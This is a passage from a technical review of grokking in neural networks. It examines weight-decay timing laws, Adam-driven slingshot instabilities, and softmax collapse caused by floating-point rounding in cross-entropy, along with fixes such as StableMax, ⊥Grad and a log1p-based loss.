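| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 434 |
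| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – |

The adjusted time is the delay multiplied by the weight decay and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio. It falls steadily from 625 to 434 across the rows. If the law were exact, it would be constant, and free shrinkage at 2ηλ would make it 500. The law gets the length of the delay roughly right for weight decays between 0.1 and 1.0, but it doesn't account for this steady fall.

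Weight decay increases tenfold over this range, but the total time to grok falls only sixfold. The total includes the time to memorise, which is about half of the 2,100 steps at a decay of 1. The adjusted times imply that the delay itself falls about twelvefold.

The measured shrinkage also supports the picture of Boursier and colleagues. At a weight decay of 1, the squared norm approached its final level at a rate of 0.00141 per step. Weight decay alone would shrink it faster, at 2ηλ = 0.002 per step, as we would expect if the training gradient holds some of the weights in place. The paper instead compares the measured rate with ηλ = 0.001 and attributes the excess to Adam.

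The networks with weight decay 0.01 probably failed to grok because the runs stopped after 15,000 steps. The paper instead concludes that decay this weak leaves no gap in norm to drive grokking. Scaled down to this decay, the measured shrinkage rate predicts that the squared norm would fall from 14,686 to about 11,900 by the end of the run, and it fell to 11,877. The adjusted times suggest that these networks would have needed over 100,000 steps to grok. At 0.001 the norm rose slightly, so the training gradient outweighed weight decay and the assumption behind the timing estimate did not hold.

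At a weight decay of 2, the norm at memorisation was no higher than the final norm, so the formula, taken literally, gives no delay. Yet the three successful runs took over 40,000 steps on average to generalise. Unless they also memorised that late, something other than shrinking weights must have delayed generalisation.

The discrepancy is larger for the learning rate. If the time to grok were inversely proportional to the learning rate, their product would be constant, but it rises from 1.68 at a rate of 0.002 to 10.04 at 0.0001. A twentyfold cut in the learning rate therefore lengthened the time to grok about 120-fold. The paper reports a good linear fit between time and the inverse of the learning rate (R² = 0.92), but the slowest runs dominate the fit. A straight line through the averages gives a negative time to grok at the two highest learning rates.

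The formula also underestimates the delay on multiplication modulo 97. The measured norms and shrinkage rate imply about 2,050 steps, but the average delay was 3,320. For addition, the paper predicts the delay from the norm at memorisation and the next 100 steps. Over 60 seeds, the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the predictions were too long. The standard deviation of the delays was about 19% of their mean, so using the average delay from earlier runs as the prediction would have been more accurate.

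Verma found similar regimes in a four-layer transformer on the same task, but at different weight decays. Grokking became likely at a decay of around 0.016, and by 0.1 nearly every run grokked. As decay increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83, a 13-fold reduction compared with the 20-fold reduction predicted by the inverse law. Verma's fitted exponent is 0.757 (95% interval 0.725 to 0.799), while the inverse law requires 1. These times probably include memorisation, which would explain part of the difference.

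Verma's networks grokked fastest at a weight decay of 2, where most of the one-layer networks failed. At 10 they collapsed, and all attention heads had identical patterns. The upper limit on weight decay therefore seems to depend on the architecture. The lower limit also varied, from 0.014 to 0.051 across four architectures, but it depends on training time as well. A fixed number of steps is enough to produce a threshold, because networks with weaker decay don't finish in time.

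### How this view relates to circuit efficiency

In both explanations, weight decay favours low-norm solutions among those that fit the training data. The maximum-margin solution of Lyu and colleagues is close to what Varma and colleagues call an efficient circuit, since the solution has the largest margin for its norm and the circuit has the largest logits for its norm. The main formal difference is that Lyu and colleagues consider the weights of the whole network, while Theorem D.4 divides the norm among separate circuits.

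Of the two versions of the norm explanation, the second accounts for ungrokking more easily. In the first, generalisation only requires a weight norm in the right range. A grokked network already meets that condition, so it is unclear why training it on fewer examples should make it memorise. In the second, weight decay keeps moving the network towards the lowest-norm solution. The efficiency argument for ungrokking then still applies, but it compares whole solutions instead of circuits.

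The norm explanation predicts when a network will generalise, but it gives less information about the mechanism the network learns. Two networks with the same norms and shrinkage rate should have the same delay, even if one adds by rotation and the other uses a different method. To know what the lowest-norm solution computes, we would have to find it, which we could do in the four-weight model but can't do in a transformer.

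A formula based only on norms also leaves out the features a network has when it finishes memorising. The paired networks of Pracher and colleagues had the same learning rate, weight decay and starting weights, but those with better early features generalised about a third sooner. Unless the temporary penalty also changed their norms, the formula would give both groups the same delay.

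## The slingshot explanation and adaptive optimisers

The delay formula can't explain networks that grok without weight decay, such as those Thilak and colleagues trained. In their experiments, test accuracy rose around the time of slingshots, and networks without slingshots did not grok.

### The slingshot cycle

The main experiments used a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights. Thilak and colleagues trained it on modular division with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. They recorded the norm of the last layer, whose weights turn the network's features into logits. They also recorded how much the features h changed at each step:

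‖new h − old h‖ / ‖old h‖

After the network had fitted its training set, these measurements went through a repeating cycle:

1. The norm of the last layer grows rapidly. The training loss stays low and the features barely change.
2. The training loss spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong again.
3. The features change quickly.
4. The norm of the last layer levels off while the training loss fluctuates. Test accuracy often steps up around this time.
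5. The norm starts to grow again.

A single run usually contains several cycles. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on modular division. Test accuracy rose at each spike in their run and reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

The cycle suggests why grokking might depend on slingshots. Growth in the last layer makes the logits larger, but the network can't learn a new method while its features stay the same. If the features change substantially only after a spike, a network that needs new features to generalise can't do so until a spike occurs. Thilak and colleagues found results that fit this idea on addition, multiplication and division. The weights below the last layer turned further from their starting direction in runs with slingshots than in runs without.

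### Where slingshots occur

Slingshots appeared on all 18 algorithmic datasets that Thilak and colleagues list, and the networks generalised on all of them. The datasets cover seven operations, each with one or more training set sizes, from 50% to 80% of the operation's table. They don't include the small training sets where grokking takes longest.

Networks trained on photographs also had slingshots. The team used small subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, so that the networks would fit them quickly. A transformer trained on 1,000 images went through five clear slingshot cycles. Convolutional, fully connected and even purely linear networks had slingshots when trained on 200 images.

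The team studied generalisation on images by training a larger transformer on 10,000 to 50,000 of them. Test accuracy usually peaked after the first slingshot, although in some settings it peaked before. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic runs, because a network may improve late in training for reasons unrelated to slingshots.

Slingshots occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide their steps by a running average of gradient size, but not with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adagrad. Adagrad also adapts its steps, but it divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum can never shrink, whereas the running average in Adam shrinks when gradients stay small.

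### What changing epsilon does

If slingshots arise from the way Adam handles small gradients, ε, the constant in the denominator of its update, should affect them. In the division runs, smaller values of ε produced more slingshot cycles and earlier grokking. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates. Every network in this sweep that grokked also had slingshots. The later journal version of the paper, *The Slingshot Effect*, repeats the claim that grokking does not occur without them.

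This is the closest the original study comes to a causal test, but changing ε also affects every other step Adam takes at low loss. The table gives the step size for a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ and the results on addition, multiplication and division.

| ε | Step as a share of the learning rate | Slingshots |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 50% | yes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9% | yes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | no |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% | no |

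At this gradient, 500,000 updates with ε = 10⁻⁵ move a weight about as far as 500 full-sized steps. This exaggerates the difference, because when a network learns more slowly, its gradients also stay larger for longer. Still, a large ε could prevent grokking by slowing late training, whether or not slingshots contribute to generalisation.

The effect of ε also depends on the task. Thilak and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 256 artificial examples, each with 128 input values, only 3 of which carried information. Of the ε values they tried, 10⁻⁵ gave the highest test accuracy, and the network that achieved it had slingshots.

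### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues suggest that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes too sharply curved for Adam, which then flings the weights into another region. They illustrate the idea with a quadratic loss. In one dimension, let the loss be ½ax², where a is the curvature, and take an optimiser that divides the gradient by its own size:

x ← x − η ax / (|ax| + ε)

This multiplies x by

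1 − ηa / (a|x| + ε)

The minimum is at x = 0. To be sure of getting closer to it at every step, we need this factor to lie between −1 and 1. The condition is hardest to meet near the minimum, where a|x| is almost zero and the factor is about 1 − ηa/ε. Convergence is therefore guaranteed if

a < 2ε / η

With a learning rate of 0.001 and the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the limit is 0.00002. For plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the limit is 2/η, or 2,000. An optimiser that rescales small gradients can therefore be unstable on an almost flat surface where gradient descent would be stable. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ raises the limit to 0.02, which is consistent with slingshots disappearing in the division runs.

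The hypothesis also suggests a link between slingshots and generalisation. If Adam can't settle where the curvature is too high, slingshots might recur until the weights reach a flatter region. Liu, Cao and colleagues likewise suggest that the spikes may help a network find flatter solutions that generalise better.

The quadratic example explains why Adam might fail to settle, but it doesn't produce a slingshot. When a is above the limit, x ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum at a distance of η/2 − ε/a. For a = 1 that is about 0.0005 on either side, and x never escapes. A network moves hundreds of thousands of weights at once, so such jumps could add up to a large change in its outputs. Explaining how they lead to a slingshot would require knowing how the weights interact, which the example leaves out.

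For evidence from real networks, Thilak and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss along the direction of each update. On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, it peaked briefly whenever the norm stopped growing. But the training loss spikes at the same moment, and cross-entropy is more sharply curved when a network's predictions are uncertain than when they are confident. The curvature would therefore probably rise during a spike whatever caused it, so the peaks don't establish that high curvature came first.

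Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, measured the curvature of the loss in the most and least curved directions. The lowest curvature stayed near zero for most of training but became negative during slingshots. Negative curvature means the loss bends downwards in that direction, so the surface is no longer shaped like the bowl in the quadratic example.

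There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the hypothesis. Liu, Cao and colleagues point out that earlier work on cross-entropy implies that curvature vanishes late in training, which should make the optimiser more stable. The two ideas may be compatible because Adam's curvature limit is so low, but then the outcome depends on whether the curvature falls below 0.00002 before an instability begins. Thilak and colleagues say they lack a satisfactory theoretical explanation.

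### Why Adam overshoots when gradients return

Adam's memory of past gradients can add to the instability. Suppose the gradient has been close to zero for so long that both running averages, m and v, have faded to nothing. A constant gradient g then appears. After n steps,

m = (1 − β₁ⁿ) g

v = (1 − β₂ⁿ) g²

We can ignore the correction that Adam applies early in training, because it is negligible by then. If g is much larger than ε, the size of the step relative to the normal step η is

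(1 − β₁ⁿ) / √(1 − β₂ⁿ)

β₁ is usually 0.9, so m catches up with the new gradient within a few dozen steps. With β₂ = 0.999, v takes thousands of steps, and in the meantime Adam divides by a number that is too small.

| Steps since the gradient returned | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.98 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 1.32 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
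| 200 | 2.35 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The overshoot peaks at about 6.6 times the normal step for β₂ = 0.999, the common default, and at about 1.55 times for β₂ = 0.98. Thilak and colleagues used 0.98 in their arithmetic experiments and 0.95 in most of their image experiments, so by this calculation the overshoot in those experiments was small.

A step of normal size can still do damage if the steps before it were tiny. Liu, Cao and colleagues measured the updates to the last layer around a spike, with β₂ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.001. The typical update jumped 40-fold, from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, but the larger update was still only 0.4 times the learning rate, close to the 0.45 in the first row of the table. The network had been almost stationary because its gradients were small, and then many weights changed substantially at once.

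This also explains why a larger ε helps. Adam can multiply a gradient by at most η/ε, which is 100,000 at the default settings but only 100 when ε is 10⁻⁵. In one test, Liu, Cao and colleagues waited until the training loss was exactly zero, then replaced Adam with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000. A spike followed at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network never recovered. Such a large multiplier was apparently enough to start the instability. With Adam, training resumes and the cycle repeats because the optimiser shrinks its steps again after a spike.

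Overshoot from Adam's memory of past gradients can't be essential to every slingshot, because Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots on the artificial data even with β₁ and β₂ both set to 0. With those settings, Adam has no memory, and its update is the same as in the quadratic example.

None of this explains why the gradient grows again after a period when it is very small. For networks without weight decay, Liu, Cao and colleagues attribute this growth to rounding errors in the loss. Weight decay can also make the gradient grow again, but in a different way.

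### A related cycle under weight decay

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *the slingshot helps with learning*, examines slingshots in a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The task was parity with 40 input values, 3 of them relevant. The author trained the network with AdamW, using its default weight decay and β₂ = 0.999, and first used the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − yŷ)

Here y is the right answer, +1 or −1, and ŷ is the network's output. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss is exactly zero once every output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The gradient is then zero too, so only weight decay moves the weights. Adam's average gradient m halves about every 7 steps, while √v takes about 1,400 steps to halve.

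*The slingshot helps with learning* describes a cycle in which weight decay shrinks the weights until the network no longer fits some training example well enough. The gradient then returns, and the first step is √10 (about 3.16) times the normal size, as in the table. Because shrinking the weights caused the error, this step enlarges them and the norm jumps. If the next few gradients point the same way, the steps become larger still. In the example run, the gradient returned twice without causing a slingshot, possibly because v had not yet fallen enough.

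With cross-entropy the gradient never reaches zero, but late in training it became small enough for v to decay in the same way. The author then tested the role of Adam's memory by resetting the optimiser just before each slingshot. After a reset, Adam applies its early-training correction again, which keeps the first step at the normal size. The spikes became much smaller, and the final test loss was considerably higher than in the original run. This suggests that slingshots were helping the network generalise, but the comparison used a single starting point, and the resets themselves disturb training.

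The author also compared test loss before and after slingshots in 100 runs. The median change in log test loss was −0.438 across a slingshot and −0.039 across an equally long interval without one. Artificial jumps of the same size in random directions, starting just before a slingshot, gave −0.369. If these are natural logarithms, test loss fell by about 35%, 4% and 31%, respectively. Slingshots showed a statistically significant difference from ordinary intervals but not from random jumps. This suggests that leaving the current region may matter more than the direction of the jump.

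This cycle needs weight decay to bring the gradient back, so it can't explain Thilak and colleagues' main experiments, which used none. The author found no slingshots with ordinary Adam, and could not reproduce those that Thilak and colleagues reported without weight decay or with β₁ = β₂ = 0. The author suggests that several different instabilities might produce similar loss curves.

### Early oscillations as a predictor

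Slingshots come late in training, so waiting for one saves little time when searching for settings that lead to grokking. Notsawo and colleagues looked for a sign of grokking in the first 400 steps. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the modular addition table with AdamW, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they filtered out the slow trend in the training loss and calculated the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is the sum of their squared values.

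They then mapped this early energy and the test accuracy after 10,000 steps over the same grid of settings. The patterns were similar, which suggests that the first 4% of a run may be enough to tell whether the network will generalise by the end. Learning rate and weight decay affect both maps, so the similarity doesn't show that the oscillations cause grokking. Stronger oscillations also don't always favour generalisation. High learning rates increased the oscillations without leading directly to grokking, and the networks generalised most often when both learning rate and weight decay were small.

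Notsawo and colleagues counted every network that generalised as grokking, even if there was little delay. Their signal therefore predicts generalisation within a time limit more than it predicts delayed generalisation. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses the signal as a baseline and notes that it predicts whether a network will grok, but not when.

### Do slingshots cause grokking?

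The comparison between optimisers is only weak evidence that slingshots cause generalisation. Thilak and colleagues trained their transformer on division with SGD for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as with Adam, and saw neither slingshots nor generalisation. But SGD also slows down drastically once the training loss is small, which could by itself explain the lack of generalisation. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take plain gradient descent about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. By that estimate, tripling the training time would make no difference.

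Slingshots are not sufficient for grokking either. When Thilak and colleagues varied ε across many arithmetic datasets, some networks had slingshots but did not grok.

In their own experiments, networks also reached high test accuracy by other routes. As they increased weight decay, the slingshots disappeared and the networks generalised without the long delay. They describe these runs as stable in the main text but report some remaining instability in the appendix.

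In another experiment, they rescaled the features and the last layer's weights to length 1 and divided their product by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, every logit must lie between −4 and 4, so the network can't keep lowering its loss by enlarging the logits. On the division task, test accuracy still rose late in training without visible instability, which shows that grokking doesn't always require a slingshot. This is consistent with the paper's main claim, which concerns networks without explicit regularisation. Thilak and colleagues suggest that preventing uncontrolled growth in the norm may be the most important factor.

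Varma and colleagues also obtained grokking without relying on slingshots. They trained with weight decay and calculated the loss with 64-bit numbers. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that slingshots disappear at that precision.

A better causal test would remove the slingshots without changing the optimiser. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, did this by correcting the rounding error in the loss. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, all five networks grokked faster with the corrected loss. Average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% when slingshots occurred. They also trained networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard loss, a slingshot cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. Test accuracy kept rising with the corrected loss and reached 85%.

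In these networks, slingshots delayed or damaged generalisation. The transformer of Thilak and colleagues may be different because it has a normalisation layer before the output, which rescales the features to a standard size. Larger weights before that layer don't change the logits, but they make each update smaller relative to the weights. Barron and colleagues suggest that a slingshot in such a network works like an accidental cut in the learning rate. It could help the network generalise by making later training gentler, even if it doesn't move the weights into a better region.

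## Rounding errors in the loss and their link to slingshots

Barron and colleagues removed slingshots by changing only how the computer evaluates the loss. The slingshots in their networks therefore came from a rounding error that occurs when the computer adds a very small number to 1.

### How a small number disappears

Computers store logits as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in the usual format, float32). The next number after 1 that float32 can represent is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. The computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, so adding a positive number smaller than half the gap between 1 and the next number (2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006) to 1 gives exactly 1, which is called an absorption error.

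The cross-entropy loss contains such an addition. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, software first subtracts the largest logit from all the others. If the network is right, the correct class then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax sum, and the wrong classes contribute small exponentials. Once these add up to less than 2⁻²⁴, the computed sum is 1 and the computed loss is log 1 = 0.

With a single wrong answer, a gap of 16 between the logits is not quite enough. Its exponential, e⁻¹⁶, is about 1.13 × 10⁻⁷, which rounds up to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. At a gap of 17 the exponential is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ and disappears. Prieto and colleagues and Liu, Cao and colleagues compare the exponential with the full spacing of 2⁻²³, which gives a slightly low threshold of about 16. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the threshold for rounding to the nearest number.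 It depends on all the wrong answers together, through a combined margin

m = s − log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + …)

where s is the correct logit and r₁, r₂ and so on are the others. In a format with b significant digits, the loss becomes zero when m exceeds b ln 2.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Combined margin at which the loss becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 |
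| float32 | 24 | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 |

Each problem in addition modulo 113 has 112 wrong answers. If they all have the same logit, that logit must be about 21.4 below the correct answer's logit for the float32 loss to reach zero.

The rounding error also affects the gradient. The gradient for the correct logit is the probability of the correct class minus 1, which becomes exactly zero. The gradient for each wrong class's logit is the probability of that class, which stays above zero because floating-point numbers can be extremely small. Barron and colleagues give an example with logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct.

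| Class | Exact gradient | Gradient in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| First wrong answer | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Second wrong answer | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

Prieto and colleagues named this failure softmax collapse. Training still pushes the wrong logits down but no longer pushes the correct one up.

### How collapse stops learning

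Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, using AdamW without weight decay. At every epoch they counted the training examples in collapse. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy had risen, even when they calculated the softmax in float64. With more data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when collapse set in. The accuracy it reached was highest in float64, lower in float32 and lowest in float16. Their explanation is that a small training set is easier to memorise, so the network becomes extremely confident sooner.

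The same pattern appeared when they replaced AdamW with stochastic gradient descent and divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient at each step, so collapse can stop learning even without an adaptive optimiser. With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent ran into another rounding error, in which updates were too small to change the weights. For instance, float32 numbers near 0.1 are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so at a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient below roughly 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ leaves a weight of 0.1 unchanged.

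To check that the missing gradient was responsible, the team took a network that was on course to generalise and multiplied the logits of the correct answers by zero from epoch 6,000. This blocked the gradient through those logits, and generalisation stopped. The test only roughly imitates collapse, because setting these logits to zero also changes the probabilities of the wrong answers.

### StableMax

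More digits only postpone collapse, so Prieto and colleagues also changed the softmax itself. Their version, StableMax, replaces the exponential with

f(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

f(x) = 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

and divides each value by the sum, as softmax does. For two classes with logits 10 and −10, the values are 11 and 1/11, so the wrong answer gets a probability of 1/122, or 0.8%. Softmax would give it about 0.0000002%. With logits x and −x, softmax collapses in float32 when x is about 8.3, while StableMax gets there only at about 4,095.

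With StableMax, the network grokked when trained on 40% of the addition table, whereas it had stayed at chance with the ordinary loss. It also grokked on sparse parity. These runs used no regularisation, and the weight norm rose substantially.

StableMax also keeps the gradient much larger at high confidence, because the probability of a wrong answer falls roughly as 1/x² instead of e^(−2x) as the logit magnitude x grows. Faster late training could therefore account for part of the improvement. Avoiding collapse was also not always enough for full generalisation, since label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 1, prevented collapse but left test accuracy below 100%.

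StableMax performed poorly as a general replacement for softmax. A standard image network reached 65.9% accuracy on ImageNet with StableMax and 69.3% with softmax. A small language model ranked the correct next token among its top five predictions 51.9% of the time with StableMax and 60.5% with softmax.

### Why the logits keep growing

Collapse requires very large logits. Prieto and colleagues attribute these to naive loss minimisation, a change in the weights that lowers the loss by multiplying every logit by the same number above 1. In a ReLU network without bias terms, lengthening the weight vector without changing its direction does this. After the networks fitted their training data, the updates increasingly pointed in this direction. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the update and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the update only scaled the logits.

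This could delay generalisation in two ways. Most of each update goes into scaling the logits, which doesn't change the model's answers. The falling loss also shrinks the rest of the gradient, including any part that would improve the features. If nothing limits the growth of the logits, collapse eventually follows.

To test this, the team designed an optimiser called ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the weight vector:

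g⊥ = g − ((θ · g) / (θ · θ)) θ

Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−1, −2). A gradient descent step would move the weights in the direction (1, 2), mostly making them longer. The formula leaves g⊥ = (0.32, −0.24), which is at right angles to the weights and less than a fifth as long as the original gradient. A small step against g⊥ still lowers the training loss, because g · g⊥ equals the squared length of g⊥.

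Networks trained with ⊥Grad generalised without a long period of overfitting first. A transformer trained with ⊥Grad and stochastic gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. On modular addition, ⊥Grad with AdamW and no weight decay generalised sooner than ordinary AdamW with the best weight decay the team tried.

In this account, weight decay works because it pulls the weights back along the same direction. At first, larger logits reduce the loss by more than they add to the weight penalty. Once the two effects balance, training can make progress only by turning the weight vector. Varma and colleagues also start from the pressure towards larger logits, but in their theory weight decay selects the more efficient circuit, whereas for Prieto and colleagues it only has to stop the scaling.

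The success of ⊥Grad doesn't settle which of these is right, because removing the part of the gradient along the weights keeps the weight norm nearly constant when steps are small. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already found that holding the norm fixed nearly removes the delay, as the efficiency theory also predicts.

Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by changing the input. Modular addition networks usually receive each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for that number. The researchers instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation. They conclude that the shorter codes made the table harder to memorise, so the network did not reach a perfect fit long before it generalised. The rule and the table were unchanged, so the delay is not a property of modular addition alone.

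On handwritten digits, by contrast, nearly all the training examples were in collapse from the beginning when the team enlarged a network's starting weights 100-fold. The network stopped improving without weight decay, but with it the weight norm fell, some examples left collapse and test accuracy rose. Rounding may therefore cause part of the delay in experiments that use very large starting weights and cross-entropy loss.

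### From collapse to a slingshot

Prieto and colleagues focused mainly on the missing gradient for the correct class, while Liu, Cao and colleagues worked out what the remaining gradients do.

The last layer has one weight vector for each of K classes. A class's logit is the product of its weight vector with the features h. With exact arithmetic, the gradients on the K weight vectors sum to zero, so gradient descent never moves their average, W̄. After collapse the sum is qh, where q is the total probability of the wrong answers. This starts a chain of events:

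1. The average weight vector drifts away from the average feature vector h̄. At learning rate η, each step changes W̄ by −(ηq/K) h̄.
2. The gradient on the features now includes qW̄, which changes h̄ by −ηq W̄ per step.
3. The two averages come to point in opposite directions, and each makes the other longer. Both grow by a factor of about 1 + ηq/√K per step.
4. Examples near the boundary between two classes have a larger q, so their features drift faster. Examples of the same class spread apart, and some margins shrink until the loss is no longer zero.
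5. The gradients for the correct classes suddenly return. Adam's running averages are still adapted to tiny gradients, and it takes a step typically about 50 times as large as the previous one. The loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

Liu, Cao and colleagues call the growth in the first three steps "numerical feature inflation". In their measurements, the average feature vector grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, and then rapidly. The cosine similarity between the two averages approached −1. Even the correct logits became strongly negative, which is harmless by itself because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

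The growth formula also helps explain why slingshots depend on Adam and its constant ε. With plain gradient descent, the averages would take about 100 billion steps to double for 97 classes, a learning rate of 0.001, and q = 2⁻²⁴, the value at which collapse begins. Adam can multiply small gradients by up to η/ε, which greatly shortens the doubling time.

| Adam's ε | Largest multiplier | Steps to double |
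|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 | about 1,100 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | about 11,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | about 110,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | about 1.1 million |

These figures are rough, because q changes during training and Adam scales each weight differently, but they fit the experiments. Liu, Cao and colleagues saw fewer spikes at ε = 10⁻⁶ and none at 10⁻⁵, which agrees with the results of Thilak and colleagues. The figures also fit their switch to plain gradient descent, described earlier, because the learning rate in that test equalled Adam's largest multiplier.

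The proof of exponential growth assumes plain gradient descent and equally common classes. It also assumes that features can move freely and are nearly identical for all examples of a class. The fourth step is less secure because Liu, Cao and colleagues argue for it without proving it. They hypothesize that the features and logits shrink again after a spike because the large update disrupts an alignment between the weights and patterns in the inputs.

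### Tests of the mechanism

Liu, Cao and colleagues followed the set-ups of Thilak and colleagues, without weight decay, and changed one part at a time.

| Change | Spikes |
|---|---|
| Compute only the loss in float64 and keep the weights in float32 | none |
| Subtract the mean from the logit gradients so that they sum to zero | none |
| Apply batch normalisation, which subtracts the average feature vector, just before the last layer | none |
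| Apply batch normalisation only in earlier layers | still present |
| Apply layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately, before the last layer | earlier |
| Add constant terms to the last layer | earlier |
| Cap the difference between logits at 100 | still present |

The first test places the cause in the loss calculation, since everything else in the network stayed in float32. Nanda and colleagues had previously reported that slingshots can disappear in float64. Subtracting the mean of the gradients is a more precise test of the explanation. It restores the zero sum but not the correct gradient, so the imbalance between classes appears necessary for the spikes. Batch normalisation before the last layer interrupts the feedback at another point by removing the average feature vector. The cap on logit differences rules out underflow, a different error in which exponentials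 become too small for the computer to represent.

Spikes appeared in all 20 runs on CIFAR-10 images with four of the network types, but none appeared with a fifth, ResNet18. In that network, q kept falling quickly, and the growth factor 1 + ηq/√K fell towards 1 before the feedback could build up.

Rounding doesn't explain every spike in a training curve. In a network with only 20 units per hidden layer, the loss spiked both early and late. Training in float64 removed the late spikes but not the early ones, which occurred while the loss surface was still sharply curved. Label smoothing removed the spikes caused by rounding but introduced others, which Liu, Cao and colleagues attribute to curvature. The curvature hypothesis of Thilak and colleagues may therefore describe a real instability, but not the one that causes these late slingshots.

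### Collapse without visible spikes

Slingshots occur only when nearly all the examples collapse together, which is less likely when each update uses a small random batch. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained an image network called VGG11 on batches of 256. After a million steps, about half the examples had zero loss, but no slingshot had occurred. The other half produced ordinary gradients, which kept Adam's multiplier from growing too large. The average feature vector and the logits still grew rapidly late in training, and removing W̄ slowed this growth.

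They also trained a language model with 110 million weights. Each step used about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss was exactly zero on roughly 4,000 of them. These were highly predictable, such as the "org" in "example.org". But computing the loss more precisely did not reduce logit growth here. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with the loss in float32 and 498 with the loss in float64.

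Liu, Cao and colleagues attribute the reversal to unequal token frequencies. Frequent tokens give the output layer a large average weight vector even without rounding errors, and the features grow in its direction. Collapse pushes the features and this vector in opposite directions, so rounding partly restrains the growth. Removing the average weight vector stabilised the logits. Collapse can therefore occur in language models, but its effects there can differ from those in balanced classification tasks.

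### Correcting the loss

Barron and colleagues avoid the error without using more digits or a different loss. Their method computes the small exponentials separately and never adds them to 1 before taking the logarithm. In terms of the combined margin m, the loss and the gradient for the correct logit are

loss = log1p(e^(−m))

gradient = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

The standard function log1p computes log(1 + x) accurately when x is tiny. The gradient's denominator may still round to 1, but its numerator keeps the small value. This gives the correct gradient of −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ for the logits 9, −9 and −9, and the three gradients again sum to zero. In float32 the formula works until m is about 88.

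Maaz found that an early version of the published code returned gradients that were not valid numbers when one logit was far larger than the rest. Barron and colleagues corrected the code and say that their experiments used an internal version without the fault.

With the rounding error gone, they could measure where the margin settles under weight decay. AdamW's update for a weight θ stops when

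g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

where λ is the weight decay. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the first term is roughly g/ε, and the balance requires |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. Since the gradient shrinks as e^(−m), the margin should settle near log(1/ε). In their networks, which learned addition modulo 31, the predictions for ε = 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶ were 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The measured margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8.

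Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸ therefore gives a predicted margin just above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so the ordinary loss collapses before the margin reaches that value. At ε = 10⁻⁷ the predicted margin is 16.1, below the threshold, and training settles without spikes. Without weight decay there is no such balance and the margin keeps rising, which would explain why Thilak and colleagues still saw slingshots at ε = 10⁻⁷.

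### Do networks need slingshots to generalise?

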